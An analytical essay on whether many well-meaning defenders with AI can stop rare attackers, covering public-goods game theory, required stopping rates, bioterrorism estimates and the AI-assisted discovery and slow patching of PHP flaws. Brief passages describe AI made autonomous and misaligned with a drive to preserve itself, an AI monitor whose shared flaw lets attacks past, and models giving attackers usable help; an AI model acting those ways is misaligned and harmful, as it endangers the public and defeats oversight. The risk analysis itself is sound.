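A crowd would succeed most easily at best-shot tasks, but its members are also most tempted to leave these tasks to others. Hirshleifer expected people's contributions to fall furthest short of the ideal amount in best-shot tasks, and less short in weakest-link tasks, where anyone who slacks also harms themselves. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in experiments that free riding was greatest under best shot and least under weakest link.

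*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) describes a game in which everyone in a group of n people receives a benefit b if at least one of them volunteers, and each volunteer loses c. If everyone reasons alike and acts selfishly, the chance that at least one person volunteers is 1 − (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)). When c is half of b, that chance is 65% in a group of three and 50% in a group of a hundred. A larger group would be less likely to include a volunteer, contrary to what the best-shot formula suggests, because each person's probability of volunteering, p, falls so fast as the group grows.

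Real people did much better. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 participants play this game once, for a benefit of 10 euros and at a cost of either 5 or 8. In the two groups of about a hundred, roughly a fifth of the members volunteered, and all 16 groups with 15 or more members had at least one volunteer. The groups of three did worst, and at the higher cost only 41% of them had a volunteer. Volunteers in the game gave up at most 8 euros and could not fail, whereas a real defender might spend six months searching for flaws and find none. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to believe that best-shot defence will fail because everyone waits for someone else to act.

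The evidence on weakest-link tasks is less encouraging. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* reports that in earlier experiments, groups that started large never coordinated efficiently. Groups that started small did, and they continued to do so as they added members who knew the group's history. An industry with a dozen DNA suppliers might develop good habits this way, but a billion people who all receive AI in the same year would be starting as a large group.

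When a defense requires a threshold number of participants, the last ones needed are the hardest to recruit. Bauch and Earn (2004) observe in *Vaccination and the theory of games* that once enough people are immune, even a slight risk from a vaccine outweighs the risk of catching the disease, so self-interested people may stop vaccinating before the disease is eradicated. The size of this shortfall depends on the disease. Brettin, Rossi–Goldthorpe and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Ebola could be eradicated through voluntary vaccination* that it would be negligible for Ebola, which kills about half of the people it infects.

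Deliberate attacks may be harder to prepare for. One likely reason is that people would be weighing the vaccine against an attack that might never come. Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003), in *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy*, modelled voluntary vaccination against a possible smallpox attack and found that the shortfall in vaccination would substantially increase expected deaths. But theory may be too pessimistic here as well, since participants in a laboratory experiment by Lim and Zhang (2020), in *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, did reach herd immunity voluntarily.

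Varian proposes a legal standard of care for weakest-link tasks. A court sets the level of effort that everyone owes, and anyone who falls below it pays for the damage when the system fails. Making people pay regardless of how careful they were doesn't work as well, because a participant who expects full compensation has little reason to be careful, and a weakest-link task depends on everyone being careful. Relying on volunteers is reasonable for finding flaws, but it works poorly for screening DNA orders because the supplier that matters most would never volunteer.

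### When the attacker chooses the target

The weak links discussed so far failed through bad luck or neglect, but a malicious actor looks for them. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) analyses a contest in which an attacker with budget Y and a defender with budget X divide their money among C targets, and the defender must hold all of them. The defender succeeds with probability X/(2CY) if X is less than CY, and 1 − CY/(2X) if X is larger. With equal budgets, the defender succeeds half the time when there is one target and 5% of the time when there are ten. The defender would have the same 5% chance with one target if the attacker had ten times as much money.

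LeCun's claim that good people are more numerous and better funded looks less reassuring if each new defender brings both a budget and a new target, as a new company with its own network does, because X and C then grow together and cancel out. In that case, an attacker with ten times the budget of a single defender wins 95% of the time, whether there are a hundred defenders or a million, even when the defenders pool all their money.

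The model is deliberately extreme, since it makes every target equally exposed and every loss total, which is true of few real systems. But attackers don't need many participants the way defenders do. In *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016) study a group of attackers who need only one success against a group of defenders who are only as strong as their weakest member. When everyone values winning equally, one attacker makes all of the attacking group's effort and the rest free ride.

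### The hospital and the DNA supplier

Whether a defence is a weakest-link task depends on who suffers when one defender fails. If a hospital doesn't install a security update, criminals who break in can lock its records and endanger its patients, but a hospital in the next city that did install the update is still protected against that flaw. If a DNA supplier doesn't screen its orders, someone could buy the makings of a dangerous virus and start an epidemic among people with no connection to the company, and screening by its competitors wouldn't protect them.

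Brooks raised much the same point against Hirshleifer's island. A nervous inhabitant of Anarchia can build a dyke all the way round their own land, including along the boundary with a careless neighbour. He imagines a square island split equally between two owners. If they cooperate, they build along the island's four sides. If one owner walls off their own half, they build the equivalent of three sides and the neighbour needs only two, so protecting the whole island takes five sides instead of four. This is wasteful, but the careful owner stays dry even if the neighbour builds nothing.

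A hospital can protect itself from a cyberattack by patching its software, running a firewall and keeping backups offline. Most people can't isolate themselves from an epidemic for long. They could stay at home or wear respirators for a while, but somebody has to harvest food and nurse the sick. This is why one supplier that doesn't screen orders is much more dangerous than one unpatched hospital, even though each is the careless member of a group.

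If the hospital shares a network with other hospitals, its neglect may let an intruder into theirs. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) models many defenders facing one attacker. In the model, good security at one target makes an attack less likely to spread to others, but it also makes the attacker more likely to choose another target. When the targets depended heavily on each other, splitting control among a moderate number of defenders led to serious underinvestment in security, but splitting it among very many gave nearly the best possible result. When the dependence was weak, splitting control further tended to make defenders spend too much. So many separate defenders don't always protect a connected system worse than a few would.

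It is enough for some defenders to succeed when one success is easy to copy and reaches everyone who needs it, as when a maintainer rejects malicious code before anyone has installed it. Almost all must succeed when an attacker can seek out the careless ones and the harm spreads to people who were careful. Hospitals that are not connected to each other fit neither case, because each one that installs the fix protects itself. A country where 95% of them have installed it is much better off than one where half have, even though an attacker can still get into the remaining 5%.

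## How often defence must succeed when attempts repeat

A country can live with 5% of its hospitals unpatched because a break-in at one does limited damage, which the hospital can eventually repair. But for attacks that could kill millions of people, what matters is the stopping rate, the share of serious attempts that defence stops. A rate that seems excellent for a single attempt can be too low when there are a hundred.

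### The basic result

If defence stops each attempt with probability q, and the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the others, then it stops all N attempts with probability q^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − q^N. When q is 99%, that chance is about 10% over ten attempts and 63% over a hundred.

The same formula gives the stopping rate a society needs. To keep the total risk at or below r over N attempts, q must be at least (1 − r)^(1/N). For a total risk of 1% over a hundred attempts, q must be about 99.99%, so at most about one attempt in 10,000 may get through. The table shows the largest share that may get through in other cases.

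| Serious attempts | For a total risk of 50% | For 10% | For 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 95 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 100,000 |

When the total risk is small, it is roughly N × (1 − q), where N is the number of attempts and q is the chance that the defence stops each one. If there are ten times as many attempts, keeping the total risk the same requires reducing the chance that each one gets through to a tenth of what it was.

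An average stopping rate can mislead if some attackers are much better than others. If defence stops each of 99 amateurs 99.9% of the time and one hostile state half the time, the average is 99.4%, which would suggest a 55% chance of stopping all hundred. The real chance is 45%, and nearly all the danger comes from the state.

With any fixed stopping rate below 100%, a catastrophe becomes almost certain if attempts continue for long enough, but the stopping rate can improve over time. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century, whereas a risk that starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years adds up to only about 14%, however long attempts continue. A defence that starts out weaker but keeps improving can therefore be safer in the long run than one that stays the same.

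### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known argument that a few malicious people could be enough to destroy civilisation in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies acquire far stronger policing and global governance than they have now. By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

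He illustrates it with a counterfactual. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have such weapons. Suppose that physicists in the 1930s had instead found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Banning glass wouldn't get rid of the existing pieces, and any inventive science student could work out the method.

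Such a world would be in danger from what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He argues that any large enough group will include some of these people, motivated by ideology, revenge, delusion or a wish to see what happens. If one person in ten million would use such a weapon, there will probably be no attempts when a thousand people can build it, but about a hundred when a billion can.

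This is a problem for the first premise of distributed defence, that well-meaning people far outnumber malicious ones. In the example, N is still a hundred even though 99.99999% of people are harmless. A larger majority of well-meaning people helps only if it reduces the number of attempts or stops more of them.

Bostrom relies on the law of large numbers, which implies that the number of attackers will be close to the population multiplied by the rate. But the law doesn't supply the rate, so the size of N has to come from evidence. If the true rate were one in a trillion, a billion capable people would most likely include no attackers at all. Many people who would like to see a global catastrophe also never try to cause one, or soon give up.

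### How many attempts to expect

Very few people have tried to cause mass death with the weapons that worry Bostrom. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year. The only one that killed anybody was the 2001 anthrax letter attack in the United States, which killed five people. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives a similar figure of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 through 2019.

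Public records miss some attempts. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some specialists he spoke to thought more than ten people a year there intend to use it, which would be over 30 times the official rate. Attempts also come in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s. If one attack inspires others, N could be near zero for decades and then jump.

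Researchers have tried to estimate N by multiplying the number of people able to attack by the chance that each one tries. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, assumed that E people or groups could end civilisation and that each does so with probability P in a given year. Civilisation then survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey), and its median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. For E he used the roughly 180,000 scientists who had written at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if P were one in a million for each of them, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. If an attack also required a lot of money, and only 2,755 people or organisations had enough, it would be 251 years.

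These figures are alarming mainly because every attempt in the model succeeds. If each of 180,000 people has a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt each year, there will be one attempt every five or six years on average. If defence stopped 99% of those attempts, the median survival time would rise from 3.8 years to about 385 years. The one-in-a-million rate is also an assumption.

Righetti looked for evidence on each number, for the narrower case of a lone attacker or very small group who engineers a virus. He estimated that about 89,000 people have the skill and money to make one and could get past practical obstacles such as the police. He then compared such attacks with violence he thought was more common, including mass shootings and attempts to assassinate American presidents. He put the rate at about 0.3 attempts a year per million people with doctorates in laboratory biology,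 and a tenth of that for people with a science degree but no doctorate. This gives roughly one capable attempt per century. He thought about one in five of these would start an epidemic that killed at least 10,000 people, and he estimated a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year overall.

If AI coached people through laboratory work and attack planning, Righetti estimates that the number of capable people would rise to 981,000 and the annual chance of an epidemic to about 1%. This implies a capable attempt about every twenty years, and raises the chance of an epidemic over that period from 3% to 19%. But his 90% range for the annual chance runs from 0.15% to 13%, or from 3% to 93% over twenty years. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed his work gave a lower median estimate of 0.6% a year.

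AI might also increase N without making anybody more malicious, because many attackers give up before finishing. Righetti estimates that of those who spend a month on such a project, 32% would persist for three months and only 8% for a year. If AI cut the necessary work from a year to three months, about four times as many would last long enough to finish. Similarly, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as saying that disturbed people without skills might benefit most from AI that makes killing easier.

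Some evidence suggests that violent people are using AI. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a notable rise during 2025 in cases where terrorists and violent extremists used AI to plan or research attacks. Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 leading models simple questions that an attacker might ask, and about a third of the answers contained usable help. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report about requests made in the summer of 2025. Most of those requests concerned poisons, and asking a chatbot about poison is far from a serious attempt to cause an epidemic.

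*Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* (2026) is sceptical that AI will change the threat much, because terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. The Provisional IRA, for example, timed many of its bombs with a Swiss device made to remind drivers when their parking was about to expire. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical, biological and radiological weapons and has yet to show a serious ability to use them. The article finds that AI has so far made terrorists' research more efficient without giving them new abilities.

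This account fairly describes the record and is a good reason not to assume a hundred attempts, but it is less reassuring about the future. If terrorists avoid biological weapons because they are difficult, a tool that makes them easier removes that reason for avoiding them.

### A formula for the overall risk

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has suggested a way to combine such estimates for rogue AI. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), asks readers to assign probabilities to four statements, all of which assume that governments make no relevant changes to the rules:

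- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone on Earth will deliberately give such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if achieved.
- C: if A is true, someone on Earth will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself.
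- D: if A happens and then B or C, existing defences will protect us from catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D). The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. Suppose P_A is 50%, P_B is 80%, P_C is 50% and P_D is 90%. The chance that neither B nor C happens is 20% × 50% = 10%, so the middle factor is 90%. The total risk is 50% × 90% × 10% = 4.5%.

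P_D looks like a stopping rate, but it covers every attempt at once. Someone who thinks "we'd stop nine out of ten of these" and enters 90% has made a mistake, unless there is only going to be one. P_B and P_C don't reveal the number of attempts either, since "someone on Earth" is equally true of one person and of a thousand. With the other numbers unchanged, and a defence that stops 99.9% of individual attempts, the result depends heavily on N:

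| Attempts | P_D | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 90% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 28% |

Bengio says that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost the same factor. The example supports this, because going from 1,000 attempts to one would cut the risk about 630-fold.

Supporters of distributed defence could object that statement D mentions only existing defences, whereas their argument is that defenders would have the new AI too. Bengio agrees that safe AI could help defend against misused or rogue systems, but he would not rely on it alone.

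### An attacker must pass every stage

The required stopping rates are less daunting because an attacker can fail in many ways. An attacker may have to choose a workable method, obtain materials, build the weapon, avoid the police and deliver the weapon. If each of these five stages has a 50% chance of success, the whole plan works about 3% of the time. Society then starts with a stopping rate of about 97% against that attacker, much of it due to the attacker's incompetence.

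If AI raised each stage's chance of success to 80%, the plan would work 33% of the time. The plan would be ten times as likely to work, even though no stage's chance of success had doubled. Defenders benefit from the same multiplication when they make every stage a little harder.

Multiplying the success rates of the stages assumes that passing one stage makes passing the next no more likely. This is rarely true of people, since someone who has managed difficult laboratory work is probably also better than average at whatever comes next. Suppose there are five stages, and half of all attackers are competent and pass each stage 80% of the time, while the other half pass each stage 20% of the time. The average at each stage is still 50%, but 16% of plans now succeed instead of 3%, nearly all of them by competent attackers. Righetti raised his estimates for this reason.

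Attackers can often try again after a failure. Two tries at each stage with a 50% chance of success raise that stage's chance to 75% and the whole plan's to 24%. However, retrying takes time and money and gives defenders a second chance to notice the attack.

### Layers of defence and the faults they share

Repetition can also help defenders. If an attack has to get past three independent layers, each of which stops 90% of what reaches it, only one attempt in 1,000 gets through. A fourth such layer would lower that to one in 10,000, which meets the standard for a hundred attempts. This is probably the best reason to think that a society of imperfect defenders could stop enough attacks.

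Later layers tend to do worse than tests on ordinary attacks suggest, because they face attackers who were good enough to beat the earlier layers. If the first layer stops 90% of attempts, the second stops 70% of what reaches it, and the third stops only 50%, then 15 attempts in 1,000 get through all three.

A common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several defences at once, is a bigger problem. Suppose a company uses the same AI model to review code, monitor its network and approve unusual payments, and 1% of attacks exploit a flaw that makes the model miss them in all three jobs. The three layers then let through 1.1% of attacks instead of 0.1%. In general, if a share c of attempts exploits the common fault and each of k layers stops a share d of the rest, the share that gets through is c + (1 − c)(1 − d)^k. Adding layers shrinks only the second term, so the total in this example can't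 fall below 1%. Over a hundred attempts, that means at least a 63% chance of catastrophe.

The total risk depends on whether the 1% applies to each attempt separately or only once. The 1% might be the chance that the model has such a flaw at all. If it has no such flaw and the other layers are excellent, the defences stop all hundred attempts, so the total risk stays close to 1%. But if the flaw exists and an attacker finds it, everyone who learns of it can get through until someone fixes it.

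To lower the floor, defenders need layers that fail for different reasons. A second company's model helps somewhat, though models trained on similar data may share blind spots. A backup that is physically disconnected from the network still works when every model has failed. A million defenders using the same AI may therefore provide fewer independent layers than three defenders using different methods.

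### Deterrence

Defence can also reduce the number of attempts. If defence stops 99% of attempts, cutting them from a hundred to twenty lowers the total risk from 63% to 18%. Stopping 99.8% of a hundred attempts would have the same effect.

Threats of punishment work best on attackers who have something to lose and expect to be identified, as most governments and many criminals do. Such threats work badly on the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", whom he defines by their willingness to accept great personal losses.

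The prospect of failure may deter people who aren't deterred by punishment. Righetti suggests that someone who expects a year's work to bring a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects a 20% chance after three months. If so, a better defence would stop more attempts and discourage people from starting others. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, had several failed attempts at biological weapons such as anthrax before it turned to nerve gas. The cult remained violent, but nerve gas doesn't spread from person to person. Diverting an attacker from a catastrophic weapon to a less deadly one can save many lives.

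### "Attackers need to succeed only once"

After failing to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb at a Brighton hotel in 1984, the IRA told the British government that the IRA had to be lucky only once, while the government would have to be lucky every time. Security specialists often say much the same about attackers and defenders.

Within a single attempt, the saying is nearly reversed, because the attacker has to pass every stage and the defender wins by blocking any one of them. The saying is true of a series of attempts when one success would be catastrophic and irreversible. Bostrom's example is a germ that a team of five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after a single release. Only one team would have to succeed, so the strict figures in the table apply.

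They don't apply to his easily made nuclear bomb, because one bomb destroys one city. Suppose that civilisation would collapse only if at least 100 out of 1,000 attempts succeeded. Stopping about 92% of attempts would then keep the risk of collapse near 1%, whereas defenders would have to stop 99.999% if a single success would cause collapse. Even if civilisation survived, about 80 cities would be destroyed.

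The saying is wrong for smaller attacks. Euro Security's *New report* gives European Union figures for 2023, when attackers completed five of 14 attempted jihadist attacks, killing six people, and the other 64% were stopped. If two attempts were made with a civilisation-ending weapon and each had the same chance of being stopped, there would be a 59% chance that at least one succeeded. Police would have to do far better against such plots. They might do better, since all five completed attacks were carried out by people acting alone, and a more elaborate plan would give police more to detect.

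A society that can recover from each attack needs to keep damage from accumulating faster than it can repair it. Suppose attackers make a hundred attempts a year to black out a region, 10% succeed, and restoring power takes a month. On average, slightly less than one region is without power at any time. With a thousand attempts a year, the average rises to about eight, and a region without power may no longer be able to borrow engineers and spare transformers from its neighbours. Halving the repair time would help as much as halving the share of attacks that succeed.

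## Computer attacks: whether AI in everyone's hands favours the defender

Repairing a power network after a cyberattack is slow, so it is much better to keep attackers out. In the 2026 essay that Meta published, Zuckerberg predicts that systems will become more secure if everybody has a superintelligence for cybersecurity, because it "would help harden and update every system".

For that to happen, somebody has to find each flaw, somebody has to write a repair (a patch), and the owner of every affected machine has to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, has helped somewhat with writing repairs, and has helped least with installing them.

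### When more searching helps the defender

The theory that best supports Zuckerberg comes from *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, two researchers who study how AI affects security. For software flaws, they argued that giving both attackers and defenders more resources helps the attackers at first and the defenders later.

In a simple model, a program has 20 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. Each side finds any given flaw with probability p, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − p). On average the attacker has 20p(1 − p) usable flaws, and the chance of having at least one is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^20.

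All this assumes that the machine's owner installs the repairs. If the owner never does, the attacker can also use the flaws that the defender found, because a published repair reveals the flaw it fixes. If the attacker can work out an attack from every published repair, the attacker can then use 20(1 − (1 − p)²) flaws on average.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the owner installs repairs | Chance of at least one | Usable flaws if the owner never does |
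|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% | 15 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% | 19.8 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% | 20 |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 2% | 20 |

When attacker and defender are both bad at finding flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the defender's repairs seldom remove a flaw the attacker would have found. As both get better at searching, they find more of the same flaws, until the defender has already repaired nearly everything the attacker finds. Better AI can therefore favour the defender even if the attacker has equal access to it.

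But improvements in AI make the program less secure at first. If each side finds 10% of the flaws today, the program will be less secure than it is now until each side finds more than 90%. An owner who never installs repairs only becomes less secure, because every improvement in the defenders' search gives attackers a longer list of flaws they can still exploit on that owner's machine.

The theory also holds only if the number of flaws is limited. Programmers keep writing new code, and if each new version of a program adds new flaws, the search never ends. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* reports that the main US database of software flaws added more than 17,000 a month in October and November 2026, about four times the 2025 average. The count alone doesn't show whether defenders are clearing a backlog that will eventually run out or there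 are far more flaws than anyone thought.

Defenders also have to look for weaknesses in their own systems. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence, since those that spend nothing will lose to any attacker who spends something. A dental practice, for example, may have an excellent AI model but use it only to write letters to patients.

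The result doesn't carry over to every technology either. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between the kinds of conflict they reviewed, and missiles probably favour the attacker however much both sides spend. The paper adds that these differences matter most when AI approaches the limit of what is possible in some field. The well-meaning majority can no longer count on having better AI than the attackers at that point, so safety depends on which side the technology favours. Software is a hopeful case, because if both sides could find every flaw, attackers would have nothing to use against owners who keep their software patched.

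### How much AI has helped with finding and fixing

The best controlled evidence for the defender is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025 with systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, and the systems searched 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results:

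| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

The teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. These totals pool all seven teams, so a defender who runs only one of the systems should expect to find fewer flaws. Planted flaws may also be easier than the ones programmers make by accident.

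The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs but, as CyberScoop reported, none of the six in programs written in C, an older language that much basic software still uses. So even in the contest, the systems were better at finding flaws than at fixing them.

DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task, but the teams often duplicated each other's tasks. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000, or roughly $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws the teams found. That is still cheap for an important program, since companies sometimes pay outsiders hundreds of thousands of dollars for a single flaw.

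The systems also worked outside the contest. DARPA offered the finalists up to $10,000 for each important open-source project they helped, and by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The teams agreed to publish their systems for anyone to use, including attackers. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI built for defence can also speed up attacks, and say that how to give defenders the advantage remains an open question.

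AI companies' security teams have seen a similar change. According to IPinfo, Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws, now finds several a week in software where it used to find a few a year. The team also thinks AI has made attackers faster.

Defenders do best when they find a flaw before anyone depends on the flawed system. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude helped to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents, designed so that even a quantum computer could not forge a signature. Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so no machines needed repair. But few products get this much scrutiny before release. Cryptographers expect to spend years attacking each other's proposals before anyone uses them, while a company that makes internet-connected fridges wants to start selling them quickly.

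An AI's report of a possible flaw in software already in use is only the start of the work. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes how one engineer used AI to scan projects written in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites. The engineer prepared demonstrations of the possible flaws, and the projects' volunteer maintainers decided whether each was a security problem, an ordinary bug or a false alarm. The engineer found nearly all the maintainers helpful, but their time is limited.

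The foundation that supports PHP has one full-time employee, its director Elizabeth Barron, and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Barron told Reuters that AI makes programmers more efficient but has also added to their work. She said PHP receives nearly twice as many proposed changes as a year earlier, without twice as many people to review them (The Straits Times, *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*). If a million well-meaning people each ask their AI to look for flaws in PHP, the same few reviewers will have to read the results.

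### PHP2Shell, from discovery to repair

The largest real test so far came in October 2026 and involved two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell. They could let an attacker run code on a website's server without logging in. Because the flaws were in PHP itself, a website could be vulnerable even if its own code had no mistakes.

PHP's developers had noticed signs of one of them in 2024, after an outside security review. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, explains why they didn't repair it. Nobody knew how to turn it into an attack, and every proposed repair had drawbacks. One might have broken existing websites, another might have given attackers a new way to crash them, and a third would have required changes to many add-ons written by other programmers. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stopped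 and restarted for months.

On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began examining PHP with AI, at the foundation's request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that on 11 August a Calif researcher found a way to exploit the old problem, and that OpenAI's researchers identified it the same day. Another company, Wiz, reported a different route later that month.

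The developers then made the fix their top priority, but it took another ten weeks because it required major changes to PHP's core. They planned to publish it on 22 October and told software distributors in advance, so that updates would be ready everywhere at once.

A self-employed consultant who didn't know the news was confidential posted it on a forum on 20 October to warn other PHP users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Others leaked it as well. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*, Calif then published a video of a working attack by mistake, and the software company Chainguard released repaired versions hours before everyone else, which gave attackers a chance to study the changes. The PHP team brought its release forward by a day.

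Everyone known to have leaked it was on the defenders' side. Keeping a secret until an agreed date is a weakest-link task, so it gets harder as more defenders take part. If 200 people know about a flaw and each has a 99% chance of keeping quiet, there is only a 13% chance that nobody talks.

Some organisations responded by going offline. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* lists the Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia among them. Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws.

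### Installing the repair

IPinfo, a company that collects data about internet addresses, followed 87,865 live websites that were running supported versions of PHP and did not yet show the repair on 22 October. It compared hosting companies that update PHP for their customers with cloud services where customers have to update it themselves.

| Who installs updates | Showing the repair after 2 days | After 2 weeks |
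|---|---|---|
| The hosting company | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Each server's owner | 12.5% | 22.7% |

All the owners had access to the same free repair during a scare that made headlines worldwide. The difference was that the hosting companies' customers didn't have to do anything. Across all the websites in the study, 49% showed the repair after two weeks.

These figures are minimums, because some companies repair PHP without changing the version number that outsiders see. IPinfo thinks this can't explain most of the gap. Two-thirds of the cloud sites it followed were already at least four versions behind on 22 October, and only 16 to 18% of those showed the repair two weeks later.

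Old software is an even bigger problem. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reports that the security company Censys still counted about 32 million vulnerable PHP services nearly a week after the release. Only about 8.8 million could simply switch to a repaired version. Most of the rest ran versions that PHP's developers no longer support, and upgrading can mean rewriting parts of the website. IPinfo found that 2.8% of 265,141 websites on older versions had moved to a repaired one within two weeks.

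Zuckerberg writes that open-source software has proved more secure because many people can find its flaws and because upgrading is easy. The history of PHP, which is open source, supports at most the first of these reasons. Outsiders could examine the code and eventually found the flaws, but according to The Straits Times these had been there for a decade. Millions of owners either didn't find upgrading easy or didn't try to upgrade.

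Attackers are much faster. Attacks began about 90 minutes after the website software WordPress released an emergency fix in July 2026, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Attackers began trying to use PHP2Shell within hours of the release, and perhaps earlier. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt on 17 October, three days before the public leak, and that Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaw.

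Hospitals may be the slowest to patch flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that a US health research official said at the AI Cyber Challenge final that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. An AI that writes a patch in 45 minutes makes little difference if the hospital takes over a year to install it.

### The attack that mostly didn't come

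SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports no sign of mass exploitation by 26 October, although many experts had expected a disaster with so many servers unrepaired. One laboratory's monitoring systems had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation attempts from over 600 addresses. A researcher had also recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, which he had deliberately made easy to attack.

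The real damage came later and was limited. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on Check Point security equipment from 30 October, in which intruders left hidden ways back in and sometimes used destructive tools. Other attackers targeted Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose control pages were open to the internet. Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that hackers linked to China took over 25 servers in four countries. By mid-November, ITPro had counted millions of attempts and only a handful of confirmed break-ins, though others may not have come to light.

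This is good evidence that well-meaning people with AI can find a dangerous flaw before attackers use it widely. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz did in weeks what PHP's developers had not done in two years. Their results also fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction that people who search well will find the same things. Calif and OpenAI were working together on the same code, so it is less surprising that they found the flaw on the same day. But Wiz, a separate company, found a related problem within a fortnight.

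It is much weaker evidence for giving AI to everyone. The people who found the flaws were specialists at well-funded companies, working with the developers. Most of the vulnerable servers didn't have the repair, and attackers mainly failed because the attack was difficult and, as Entrevue reports, had to be tailored to each server's exact set-up. SC Media reports that the security company Trail of Bits had built a version of the attack that worked reliably on ordinary set-ups and kept it private. If a criminal group had built the same thing in the first week, it could have done much more damage.

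The researchers were right to look for the flaws, even though finding them exposed millions of owners who weren't going to install the repair. Tom's Hardware also objects that the flaws might never have been dangerous if nobody had used AI to look for them. That would be persuasive if only defenders had AI, but the attackers were getting it too, and they would have had no reason to warn anyone.

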